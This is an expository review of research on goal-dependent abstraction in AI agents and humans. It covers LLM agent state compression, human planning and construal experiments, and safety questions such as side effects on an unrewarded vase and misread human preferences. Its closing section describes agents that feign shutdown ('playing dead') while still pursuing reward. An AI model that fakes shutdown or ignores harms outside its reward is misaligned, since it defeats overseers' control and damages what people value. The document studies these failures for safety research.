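Large language models train on text about almost everything, which might lead them to keep a full description of any situation they read about. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Zichao Li, Yanshuai Cao and Jackie Cheung used the theory of state abstraction to test this. A model read a description of objects in containers and had to move the objects between containers until they reached a required arrangement. The researchers then probed the model's activity for the information needed to predict the state of the world and the information needed to choose the next action towards the goal.

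Fine-tuning on the task strengthened the models' tendency to keep goal-oriented information rather than the full state, as did more advanced pretraining. This is some of the most direct evidence that a network's abstractions shift towards its task. It doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because fine-tuning gives a model new data as well as a new goal, and all the models had to solve the same kind of problem. Comparing two models fine-tuned on the same scenes for conflicting goals would show whether each drops information that only the other needs.

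One can also leave the model alone and look for the least information it needs. A language model that acts as an agent usually receives the entire record of its observations and actions before each step, and the record soon fills with irrelevant text. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced this record with a short state that a program updates after every step:

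$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

The program $\phi$ combines the previous state with the latest observation $o_t$ and the action $a_{t-1}$ that led to it, and then discards the raw text. An evolutionary search for a good program also uses language models, this time to change and combine existing candidates. The search favours programs that produce short inputs, and accepts only those that keep the agent's success rate close to what it achieves with the full record.

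This standard is weaker than those in the hierarchy of Li, Walsh and Littman. The program doesn't have to preserve values or even the agent's choice of action, because many tasks have several solutions and the agent only has to reach one.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on ten families of tasks in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The learned states shortened the agent's average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. The agent's success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full record, a difference well within the margin of error. These tasks therefore did not require most of what the agent had been reading.

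Readable programs produce the states, so people can inspect exactly what the agent remembers and drops. The experiment shows what information is enough for an agent to succeed, but not how a goal would shape the concepts inside the language model, because it kept the model fixed and did not compare different goals on the same data.

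## How people simplify a problem in order to plan

When people call an AI's concepts alien, they are comparing them with human concepts. If human concepts also change with people's goals, they are a less fixed standard than they seem. Researchers can't raise people from birth on different rewards, but they can give people different problems and goals and measure which parts of a situation they keep in mind.

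### Choosing which details to keep

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people plan with a simplified version of a problem, called a construal. Someone dragging a coffee table across a living room might leave the couch out of the plan. This saves effort if the couch is out of the way, but not if they back into it.

The theory treats a problem as an MDP in which several separate causes determine what happens next. In a maze, for example, each obstacle has the effect of stopping anyone who walks into it. A construal $c$ is a subset of these causes. The person finds the best plan, $\pi_c$, for an imagined world that contains only this subset, and then carries it out in the real world. The value of the construal is

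$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c).$$

Here $U(\pi_c)$ is the plan's utility in the real world, and $C(c)$ is the number of causes in the construal. Value-guided construal is the hypothesis that people choose construals that make this difference high.

Suppose someone has to walk from the bottom-left to the bottom-right cell of the three-by-three grid, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Obstacle A blocks the direct route by filling the bottom middle cell, while obstacle B is out of the way in the top middle cell. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues use, the total penalty is 100 for pushing against an obstacle forever and 3.94 for a four-step detour.

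| Obstacles kept | Plan | Utility in the real maze | Cost of detail | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right, right | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| B | Right, right | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A | Up, right, right, down | −3.94 | 1 | −4.94 |
| A and B | Up, right, right, down | −3.94 | 2 | −5.94 |

The best construal keeps A and drops B, but the reverse is true for someone who has to cross the top row instead.

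This simplification changes only what the person expects to happen. It leaves the states, actions and utilities alone and doesn't merge any cells, so it is closer to value equivalence than to bisimulation. The planner who drops B has a false belief about the top middle cell, but the plan never depends on it.

### The maze experiments

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with 825 online participants, who used arrow keys to move a circle through mazes of 11 by 11 cells. Every maze had the same cross of walls in the middle but a different arrangement of obstacles. In the first experiment, each of the twelve mazes had seven obstacles, which allow 128 construals. The model evaluated every construal, gave better ones higher probabilities, and used these to calculate the probability that a person would include each obstacle. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data.

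After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and Ho and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. When the model's probability for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, awareness was 0.13 higher on average. The researchers also split the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, once by the model's probability and once by average awareness. The two splits agreed well, with an effect size of 0.52, which is conventionally considered large.

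Because people might remember an obstacle only from walking past it, the obstacles in a second experiment disappeared at the first step, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. On half the trials, participants were stopped after two steps to give their ratings. The effects were nearly as large as in the first experiment, at 0.12 for full trials and 0.11 for shortened ones.

A third experiment used four "critical" mazes, which included obstacles that were far from the best route but still mattered for the plan, for example because they blocked a shorter route. Half of the participants rated their awareness, and the other half took a memory test in which they chose which of two positions an obstacle had been in. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's probability nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

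In two further experiments, one with each set of mazes, the obstacles were invisible until participants moved the mouse over them. The same increase in the model's probability roughly doubled the odds that someone would uncover an obstacle.

Ho and colleagues compared the theory with ten other predictors. Two came from search algorithms that try out sequences of moves, and two used the successor measure. The rest described position, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the route. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed each in turn to see how much the fit got worse. The table gives this loss in points of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score that balances fit against the number of predictors.

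| Experiment and measure | Participants | Loss without construal | Largest loss without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mazes, awareness | 161 | 499 | 1,080 (distance to path taken) |
| Planning in advance, awareness after full trials | 162 | 280 | 508 (distance to path taken) |
| Planning in advance, awareness after two steps | 162 | 204 | 244 (distance to best path) |
| Critical mazes, recall | 78 | 112 | 6 (distance to path taken) |
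| Critical mazes, awareness | 78 | 484 | 72 (distance to path taken) |
| First mazes, uncovering | 167 | 292 | 163 (distance to best path) |
| Critical mazes, uncovering | 179 | 181 | 94 (overlap with expected route) |

In the first three rows, distance to the path was a better predictor than construal. Construal did far better in the critical mazes, which separated the two predictors. This is good evidence that people remember more than what lies along their route, but it comes from only four mazes, which the researchers chose because the theory made distinctive predictions about them.

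### Perceiving an obstacle and planning with it

A participant who doesn't remember an obstacle may never have noticed it, may have seen it but left it out of the plan, or may have used it briefly and then forgotten it. Ratings and memory tests given afterward can't distinguish these possibilities.

Ho and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanations with two control groups that did not have to plan. One group looked at the same mazes for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers accounted for both groups' answers, construal still predicted what the planners remembered. Its effect on recall accuracy hardly changed, but its effect on awareness in the critical mazes fell from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of the effect on awareness may therefore have come from looking and moving.

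The experiments with hidden obstacles don't settle the matter either. People who never uncovered an obstacle couldn't have judged it unnecessary by considering its effect on the plan, because they never saw it. Some other process must have led them to uncover mostly the obstacles that mattered.

da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, argue that visual attention is part of the explanation. They reanalysed the first two experiments and found that people who were aware of one obstacle also tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, whether or not the plan needed them. The theory doesn't predict this, because it considers only an obstacle's effect on the plan. The same pattern appeared in a new experiment with 35 people, who looked at the centre of each maze for six seconds while a camera tracked their eyes.

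People also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. This fits earlier evidence that people attend more easily to one side of the visual field than to both.

da Silva Castanheira and colleagues added a "spotlight" to the theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability with the mean for its neighbours within three squares. If a needed obstacle has a probability of 1 and its only neighbour is an unneeded obstacle with a probability of 0, both end up at 0.5. This version fitted all three sets of data better than the original. In the new experiment, though, it helped only when the needed obstacles were on both sides, and it did worse than the original when they were on one side.

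Participants solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the theory's predictions, which seems to conflict with the idea that ideal construals make planning easier. But nearly everyone solved nearly every maze, so performance could vary little, and the layout of the obstacles may explain part of the effect. The study also does not establish whether attention filters the scene before planning begins or follows whatever the person is already thinking about.

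### Simplifying during the search

Value-guided construal has a more basic problem as an account of what people do. Working out which obstacles can be left out requires testing plans in the full maze, which takes more work than planning with every obstacle from the start. Ho and colleagues present their calculation as a standard for the best construal, not as a description of how people find it.

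Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a model of how people simplify a problem as they plan. The planner in their model starts with almost no obstacles in memory and simulates following a route. At each step, it checks the scene just ahead. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to memory and looks for a new route. It gradually forgets obstacles it hasn't needed for a while.

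In the small maze above, this planner first simulates going right and detects A. It then plans the detour through the middle row and reaches the goal without checking the top row. It therefore arrives at the best construal without comparing alternatives.

The two accounts differ when two routes look equally short but an obstacle blocks one of them near the end. The ideal construal always includes this obstacle, while the just-in-time planner includes it only if it happens to try the blocked route first.

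Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho's experiments and found that the just-in-time and construal models predicted memory in the critical mazes about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The just-in-time model was much better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered, with correlations of 0.88 in the first mazes and 0.95 in the critical ones, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for construal.

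They then designed a test in which the just-in-time model and value-guided construal make opposite predictions. Participants saw a ball above a set of bumpers and had to say which of five sections of the floor it would land in. Some bumpers were certain to deflect the ball but didn't change where it landed. Others changed the outcome a great deal, but the ball was only about half as likely to hit them. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the second kind better, because they keep only what affects the answer. People remembered the first kind better. The just-in-time model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with memory, compared with −0.65 for value-guided construal.

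This is strong evidence against the idea that people keep exactly the details that change the result. It is weaker evidence against a role for goals, because the question still determines what people simulate. Someone predicting where the ball will land follows its path and remembers what it hits, whether or not those details change the result. Ho and colleagues also proposed their theory for choosing a route, which is a different problem from predicting a fall. In both of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the scene was static and always visible, so people could easily check the next step. Chen and colleagues suggest that people planning a trip through their home town may instead recall a ready-made set of landmarks.

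People can also save effort by limiting the sequences of actions they consider or by dividing a task into parts. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022) derives the best ways for a planner with limited computation to search. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar trade-off to the choice of subgoals and tests it on 806 people. These explanations are compatible with construal, since a planner can search selectively within a simplified problem.

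People can also continue to use a construal after moving on from the problem it was made for, so what they keep in mind depends partly on their earlier goals. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two preregistered studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people could choose between different kinds of simplification. A model that penalized both keeping details and switching to a different representation explained their good choices, mistakes and reaction times. The penalty for switching may be why people often fail to notice that a familiar object could serve a new purpose.

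### Goals and brain activity

Researchers can use brain imaging to study these changes without asking people what they remember. One experiment closely resembles the column and row rewards. In *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus* (Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues, 2023), 27 people moved a figure through four rooms arranged in a square, seeing only the room the figure was in. Two rooms contained rewards, and a picture at the start of each trial showed whether these rooms were in the same column or the same row, but not which column or row.

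The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The two rooms in a column produced more similar activity in the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex when the rewards shared a column, and the two rooms in a row did so when the rewards shared a row. The effect appeared only after participants had checked their first room and could work out where to go. People with a stronger effect in the hippocampus were more likely to choose the correct room next (a correlation of 0.43). Activity in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex preserved the square layout under both cues.

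This looks like an abstraction that merges rooms according to the goal, but the participants couldn't merge them completely, because someone looking for the second reward in a column still has to know whether to go up or down. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues explain the similarity by a code that mixes the current room with the destination. Someone in the upper room who is heading for the lower one then has much the same pattern of brain activity as someone making the opposite trip. If they are right, the brain adds information about the goal without having to discard any about the current room.

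Recordings from rats suggest a similar arrangement. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues, 2026) reports that when rats ran the same maze with different sets of goals, activity in the hippocampus encoded the current set largely independently of position. The maps for different sets therefore stayed aligned, so the rats seem to have kept one map and labelled it with the current set of goals.

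Goals also affect how the brain represents objects. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked 30 people to imagine being stranded on an island with 120 everyday items, which they had to use either to light a fire or to anchor a boat. A wooden chair, for example, is good for burning but not for anchoring. The participants' ratings of usefulness for the two goals were almost unrelated.

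In several prefrontal areas, items that were about equally useful for the current goal produced similar activity, whatever they looked like. Their usefulness for the other goal had no such effect, so the grouping changed with the goal. In visual areas, the same item produced similar activity under both goals, although some of these areas also reflected its current usefulness.

### The stock of objects and categories

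None of the maze experiments required people to invent new concepts. The researchers divided each maze into obstacles, and the theory only describes how people choose among them. The results show that goals influence which objects people attend to, but they don't explain why people see those shapes as objects. By contrast, Harwood's pixel agents had to form the categories they needed ("top half" or "rim") themselves.

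People can also create categories to suit a goal. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied examples such as "things to sell at a garage sale". Members of a common category such as fruit share many features, so we can infer a good deal about something once we know it is a fruit. But a lamp, a bicycle and some old paperbacks for a garage sale may have little in common except that their owner wants to sell them. Barsalou describes such categories as violating the correlational structure of the environment and found that they are much less established in memory than common ones.

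According to *Categories at the interface of cognition and action*, these categories become well established in memory when they are useful on many occasions. Someone who holds a garage sale every month may come to see the furniture in a house partly in terms of what would sell.

Goals also affect which members of a category seem typical. The best examples of "foods to eat on a diet" are those closest to the ideal of no calories, even though hardly any food reaches it. For common categories, resemblance to other members matters too, but closeness to an ideal still predicts how typical something seems, so even everyday categories depend somewhat on what people use them for. Most of this evidence comes from people's judgements. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* notes that there is little neural evidence about how goals determine typicality.

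The view that rewards fix concepts is best at explaining people's temporary simplifications. It predicts that people will remember a distant obstacle that matters for the plan, and that a seller will group a lamp with a bicycle if both are worth ten dollars. It doesn't explain why the seller still sees them as a lamp and a bicycle, when knowing their price might be enough for the sale.

If the range of tasks people face determines their concepts, they keep "lamp" and "bicycle" because they will need them again after the sale. The finding that repeated use makes a goal-derived category permanent supports this view. Switching between representations also takes effort, which gives people another reason to keep one that serves many purposes. In evolutionary simulations by Berke and colleagues, perception likewise became more accurate when it had to serve many goals.

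The common categories fit the view that the world determines abstractions, because they follow regularities that exist regardless of what anyone wants. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) applies a similar idea to planning. It proposes that people store a maze as a list of fragments and a program for combining them, and then plan how to search each fragment. Such a map depends more on the maze's layout than on the goal. In some of the test mazes, the shortest search cuts across the fragments, so a person who followed the fragments would take a longer route than necessary.

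The evidence from people doesn't distinguish between these last two views. A chair's parts stay together when someone moves it, which makes "chair" both a good summary of that part of the world and a useful concept for sitting, burning and anchoring. Separating the two views would require people who had faced very different ranges of tasks in the same surroundings, but the participants in these studies had all spent their lives handling furniture and walking around obstacles.

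But the shared stock does make it easier for people to understand each other's construals. Someone who has never held a garage sale understands the category as soon as they hear its purpose, because they already know the objects and what people pay for them. An observer who doesn't know the construal can still misinterpret a person's actions. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) gives an example in which a program that ignores the construal confidently infers the wrong goal.

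## When an AI's abstractions leave out what people care about

An AI that learned only from a reward may not share the objects and categories that help people understand one another. If its designers forget to reward something that people value, bisimulation does not require the AI to keep track of it.

AI safety researchers often use a vase to illustrate such omissions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe a household robot whose owner sends it to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot optimises only what its reward specifies, so it may break the vase. With state abstraction, it may also keep no record of whether the vase is broken.

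### A vase in the centre cell

Suppose a vase stands in the centre cell of the grid and breaks permanently when the agent enters that cell. A state now consists of the agent's cell and whether the vase is broken. The agent can be in any of the nine cells if the vase is broken, but in only eight if it is intact, so there are 17 reachable states.

The column reward doesn't depend on the vase, and the vase doesn't affect how the agent moves. The coarsest bisimulation therefore still has three classes, one for each column, so the abstract state contains nothing about the vase. The "always right" policy is still optimal, and it breaks the vase if the agent starts in the middle cell of the left column.

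If the designer subtracts 0.01 from the reward at every step while the vase is broken, partition refinement ends with 11 classes. The states with a broken vase form three classes, because only the column matters once the vase is broken. The eight states with an intact vase each form their own class, because they differ in which moves will break the vase, either immediately or a step later.

So exact bisimulation responds to even a tiny penalty, but approximate versions may not. The argument that bounded the bisimulation metric when one cell's reward was 0.001 lower also puts an intact state and a broken one in the same column at most 0.1 apart, while different columns are about 9 or 10 apart. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), a reissue of the 2004 paper that introduced the metric, suggests clustering states that lie within a chosen tolerance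 of each other. Any tolerance from 0.1 to 8 groups the states into the three columns again. The paper's weights make every distance ten times smaller, but breaking the vase still adds only about a hundredth as much distance as changing column.

This merger does no harm as measured by the agent's own reward. From the middle cell of the left column, the route through the vase is worth 8.1 minus 0.09 for the damage, or 8.01, while the detour is worth 7.29. An agent that kept all 11 classes would therefore break the vase too. The detour becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 0.09 per step.

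A more farsighted agent gives permanent damage more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 is just enough to make the agent go around the vase. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the metric's bounds on values to agents that don't discount, and bounds the error from merging states.

All such bounds apply to the reward the designer wrote down. If the vase's owner would put the loss at 1 per step, the owner loses 9 when the vase breaks, and no guarantee about the agent's abstraction covers that loss.

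### What nobody can read out later

If the agent's internal state contains only the column, no probe of it can determine whether the vase is broken. When all 17 states are equally likely, the best guess is that the vase is broken, which is right 9 times out of 17, and knowing the column doesn't make a better guess possible.

Consulting the agent's world model could be worse. A value equivalent model for the column reward may predict that the vase survives when the agent walks through it, because this mistake never affects a value. Someone who used the model to check a plan for damage would be falsely reassured. The search for teachable concepts in AlphaZero has a similar limit, since it can find only what the network represents.

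A new reward doesn't automatically fix the omission. Suppose the owner later adds a penalty of 1 per step for a broken vase, but the agent keeps its old abstract states. At best, it learns an average penalty for each column, which is 0.5 on the left and right and 0.6 in the middle, where three of the five states have a broken vase. The agent still goes right, through the vase. To do better, it needs a new abstraction, which it can learn only from experience with both intact and broken vases.

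The agent's camera may still show the vase, so the lost information can sometimes be recovered. But if the agent broke a vase in another room an hour ago, its memory may be the only possible source of that information.

### Why trained networks keep more than they need

Bisimulation describes which information an agent can discard without losing reward, but it doesn't predict which information training will make the agent discard. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured the difference between the two in image classifiers. They trained copies of the same network on the same images to report different features, which is close to the comparison we would want for agents with different rewards. In one set of images, small copies of one letter formed the shape of a different, larger letter. Some networks had to name the large letter and others the small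 one.

Even before one network, AlexNet, was trained, a simple decoder could identify either letter from its last convolutional layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance, because random weights scramble an image without erasing what is in it. Training made the letter that the network had to name easier to decode and the other letter harder, though accuracy for the other letter stayed well above chance. The irrelevant letter was even harder to decode from the later layers.

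The objective still made a large difference, since trained networks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task. Hermann and Lampinen also found that when two features predicted the label equally well, a network strongly favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. The other sometimes became harder to decode than in an untrained network. A network might therefore lose information about something people care about, even when its reward depends on it, if a feature that was easier to decode always indicated the same thing during training.

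Large language models start reward training with much richer representations, because they have already learned to predict text about almost everything. Two studies from 2026 examined what reward training then changes. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models on the same mathematical problems, using either supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitated worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, where it got a reward for correct answers. They then trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activity of several models with one shared list of features, to see which features each model had gained or lost.

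Reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's features, while supervised fine-tuning added many new ones and removed a considerable number of old ones. Reinforcement learning also preserved the models' abilities better. One base model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.6% on a test of common sense, an ability the mathematical reward didn't require. It scored 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after fine-tuning. The differences in features also appeared in a model from another family, Llama.

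Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a smaller model through 13 stages of reward training on mathematics. The changes were gradual and mainly involved about ten features. The largest change was more than four times as big in a late layer as in an early one. Features for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas became more active. The model kept its features for the things and units mentioned in a problem, but they became less active, which is the direction a reward-relative theory would predict.

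Much of the early improvement came from presentation. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the base model's activity without training it, the share rose to 19.2%. Longer training also produced some real gains in reasoning.

So reward training mostly preserves what large models have already learned, at least in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rewarded for correct mathematics. Neither study trained a model on a reward that conflicted with something people value, and both looked for changes with methods that can miss some of what a network represents. An agent trained on reward alone, without earlier training on prediction, has no previously learned features to preserve. Even a model that still represents the vase may not act to protect it.

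### When the AI misreads a person's simplification

An AI can also misjudge people's preferences by keeping a detail that they leave out. Suppose it watches someone cross the grid and knock over the vase. If it assumes that the person saw everything it saw, it will conclude that they don't mind broken vases, when they may not have seen this one.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer goals from behaviour, usually makes this assumption. It looks for the reward $R$ that best explains a person's path $\zeta$, and takes for granted that they planned with the true transition probabilities, $T$. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Sunayana Rane and co-workers instead infer the reward together with the simplified transitions, $\tilde T$, that the person planned with:

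$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

They bound the difference in value, in the real task, between the policies that the two methods produce:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The bound grows with the person's misunderstanding and the agent's farsightedness, but it is only an upper limit on the difference. For someone on the grid who is wrong about a single obstacle, the bound is 180, although no policy can earn more than 10.

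Their simulations show that the error can occur in practice. In one example, Alice prefers to get her coffee at a bakery rather than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. Rane and co-workers turned this into three mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid blue blocks, some of which had passable notches in a lighter blue. A simulated walker who preferred pink but overlooked the notches could reach the pink goal in only one of the mazes.

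Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, because the walker had visited yellow twice and pink once. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walker did understand the notches, the two methods performed equally well.

Rane and co-workers also showed the paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the difficult case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the standard model's, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. Rane and co-workers had also told participants that a walker might overlook the notches and would always choose the preferred goal if it seemed accessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not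 that they would think of it themselves.

### Estimating what a driver overlooks

The joint model had to consider only two construals, with or without notches. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, look for more general habits of attention. A driver from North Dakota may always watch for ice, for example, while one from southern California may ignore it. In their model, a driver chooses a construal $C$, a set of objects to attend to, with probability

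$$\pi_\lambda(C\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\text{VOR}(s,C)+H_\lambda(s,C)\big).$$

The first term is the construal's value in Ho and colleagues' theory. The second adds the driver's habits, with a weight $\lambda$ for each kind of object. The method finds the weights that make the observed driving most likely, averaged over all the construals the driver might have chosen.

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on a simple grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice, where a car slips sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random habits and recorded 125 trips by each. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but not the weight for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver attends to parked cars, whatever their habits, so it is hard to infer the habit from their behaviour.

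They then checked whether a suitable reward could explain the same behaviour without reference to attention. They took 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice and fitted a standard model that allowed for a bonus for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount factor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two icy gaps between cones about equally often, while the fitted one mostly used the first. In this case, no reward that the model could express accounted for the inattentive driver's behaviour.

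In a third test, the method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless car company. It needed about 12 minutes of driving from each. These habits concerned how other vehicles were moving, and each construal contained only one other vehicle.

The drivers under study were programs that worked exactly as the method assumes, not people, although the other vehicles followed routes recorded on real roads. These programs chose a construal once and kept it for the whole trip, whereas people notice new things on the way. Most importantly, Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the reward was known. A system that has to learn people's values doesn't know the reward, and a single path through the vase doesn't show whether the person overlooked the vase or didn't care about it. To distinguish the two, the system would need data on what the person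 does after someone points the vase out, or when the vase is impossible to miss.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues hope that people can use their theorem to extract a world model from a capable agent's choices and check the agent's plans. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is when people would need it most.

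The theorem doesn't cover the vase. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a broken vase never becomes whole again. The proof relies on this assumption because the agent has to bet on the result of many attempts at the same move, and a vase can break only once. Cifuentes also keeps this assumption. This is a serious gap because many of the harms that people most want to predict are irreversible.

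If someone replaced the vase after each accident, the theorem could apply, but only to an agent that is competent at goals involving the vase, which a column agent is not. Even with a competent agent, rare accidents could go undetected.

The method recovers the true behaviour of the environment, which isn't always what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that it can recover the agent's beliefs instead if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. This version could reveal a false belief, such as that vases bounce, but it has to assume that the agent has a world model.

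### Keeping human concerns in training

Training on more tasks is a more direct way to keep the vase in an agent's abstraction. Suppose some tasks give the column reward and others give 1 for each step that the vase stays intact. The second reward alone needs nine classes, one for each intact state and one for all the broken ones. Its common refinement with the columns has 11 classes, as with the small penalty, but intact and broken states are now up to 10 apart under the second reward, so they won't be merged under a reasonable tolerance.

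This works only if the designers include a task that depends on the vase, and they are most likely to forget the same things they forgot to reward. Training a model to predict what its camera will show doesn't require them to list what matters, because the model must keep track of a vase in view whether or not anyone thought of it. But the model needs enough capacity to represent small objects, and its training data must include vases breaking. If everyone in the recorded data walked round the vase, the model has little basis for predicting what happens when a robot walks into it.

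Once the agent represents the vase, it still has to learn that people value it. Shah and colleagues propose to infer this from the state of the house when the robot arrives. People have been walking around the house, so an intact vase suggests that they took care not to break it. The algorithm considers what people might have done before the robot arrived and searches for the reward that makes the present state most likely. In small simulated worlds, it learned to avoid the vase, and also to collect apples after seeing some in a basket. It failed when the vase stood far from any route people would have taken, because the vase would have survived whether or not they cared about it.

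*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) introduced *relative reachability*, a method that penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been otherwise. It doesn't try to infer what people want. In the comparison by Shah and colleagues, it protected the distant vase but also discouraged the robot from using up a battery to keep a toy train running, even though Alice wanted the train kept running.

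Both methods need a description of the world that includes the vase. Shah and colleagues supplied a hand-written feature that counted broken vases and a model of how the world works. On the grid, breaking the vase makes eight states permanently unreachable, so relative reachability would penalise it. But if the agent applied the method to its three column classes, all three would stay reachable and the penalty would be zero.

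### When an agent keeps accepting shutdown

The bisimulation metric depends on the agent's reward, which can be an advantage when predicting what the agent will do. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) use the metric to study whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in testing will still accept it in a slightly different environment. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. To compare two environments, they measure the distance from each state to the nearest state in the other environment and take the largest of these distances.

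Suppose that in the first environment, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average. They prove that there is some $\delta$ such that, if a second environment is less than $\delta$ away and each of its unsafe states is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from every safe one, then every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal reaches a safe state within $N+1$ steps on average.

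The condition on unsafe states rules out "playing dead". Suppose an agent with the column reward appears to shut down, but earns 0.001 per step while it waits and has a 0.001 chance at each step of returning to the right column. People would care a great deal about the difference between this state and a real shutdown. With unit weight on the reward, however, the metric distance between the two is only about 0.1, the same as between the intact and broken vases. Gunter and colleagues construct environments of this kind that are arbitrarily close to a safe one, but in which no nearly optimal policy ever reaches real shutdown. Their change to the environment redirects every route to shutdown into the false shutdown, so the agent doesn't need to plan any deception.

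The theorem also requires a known reward and a nearly optimal agent, so it doesn't help if training produced an agent with some other goal. The permitted change, $\delta$, may be too small to be useful, and the metric takes a lot of computation for large environments. The definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it eventually shuts down. Adding a small chance of accidental shutdown to every step would make any environment safe in this sense.

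Gunter and colleagues prove a second result, which doesn't involve a reward, for fixed policies such as language models. Two situations count as similar if the model's internal representations of them are close, and the probability of shutdown can fall only so quickly as those representations change. This result doesn't require computing the bisimulation metric and allows for a small chance of failure, but it covers only changes that leave the model's inputs close to those in testing.
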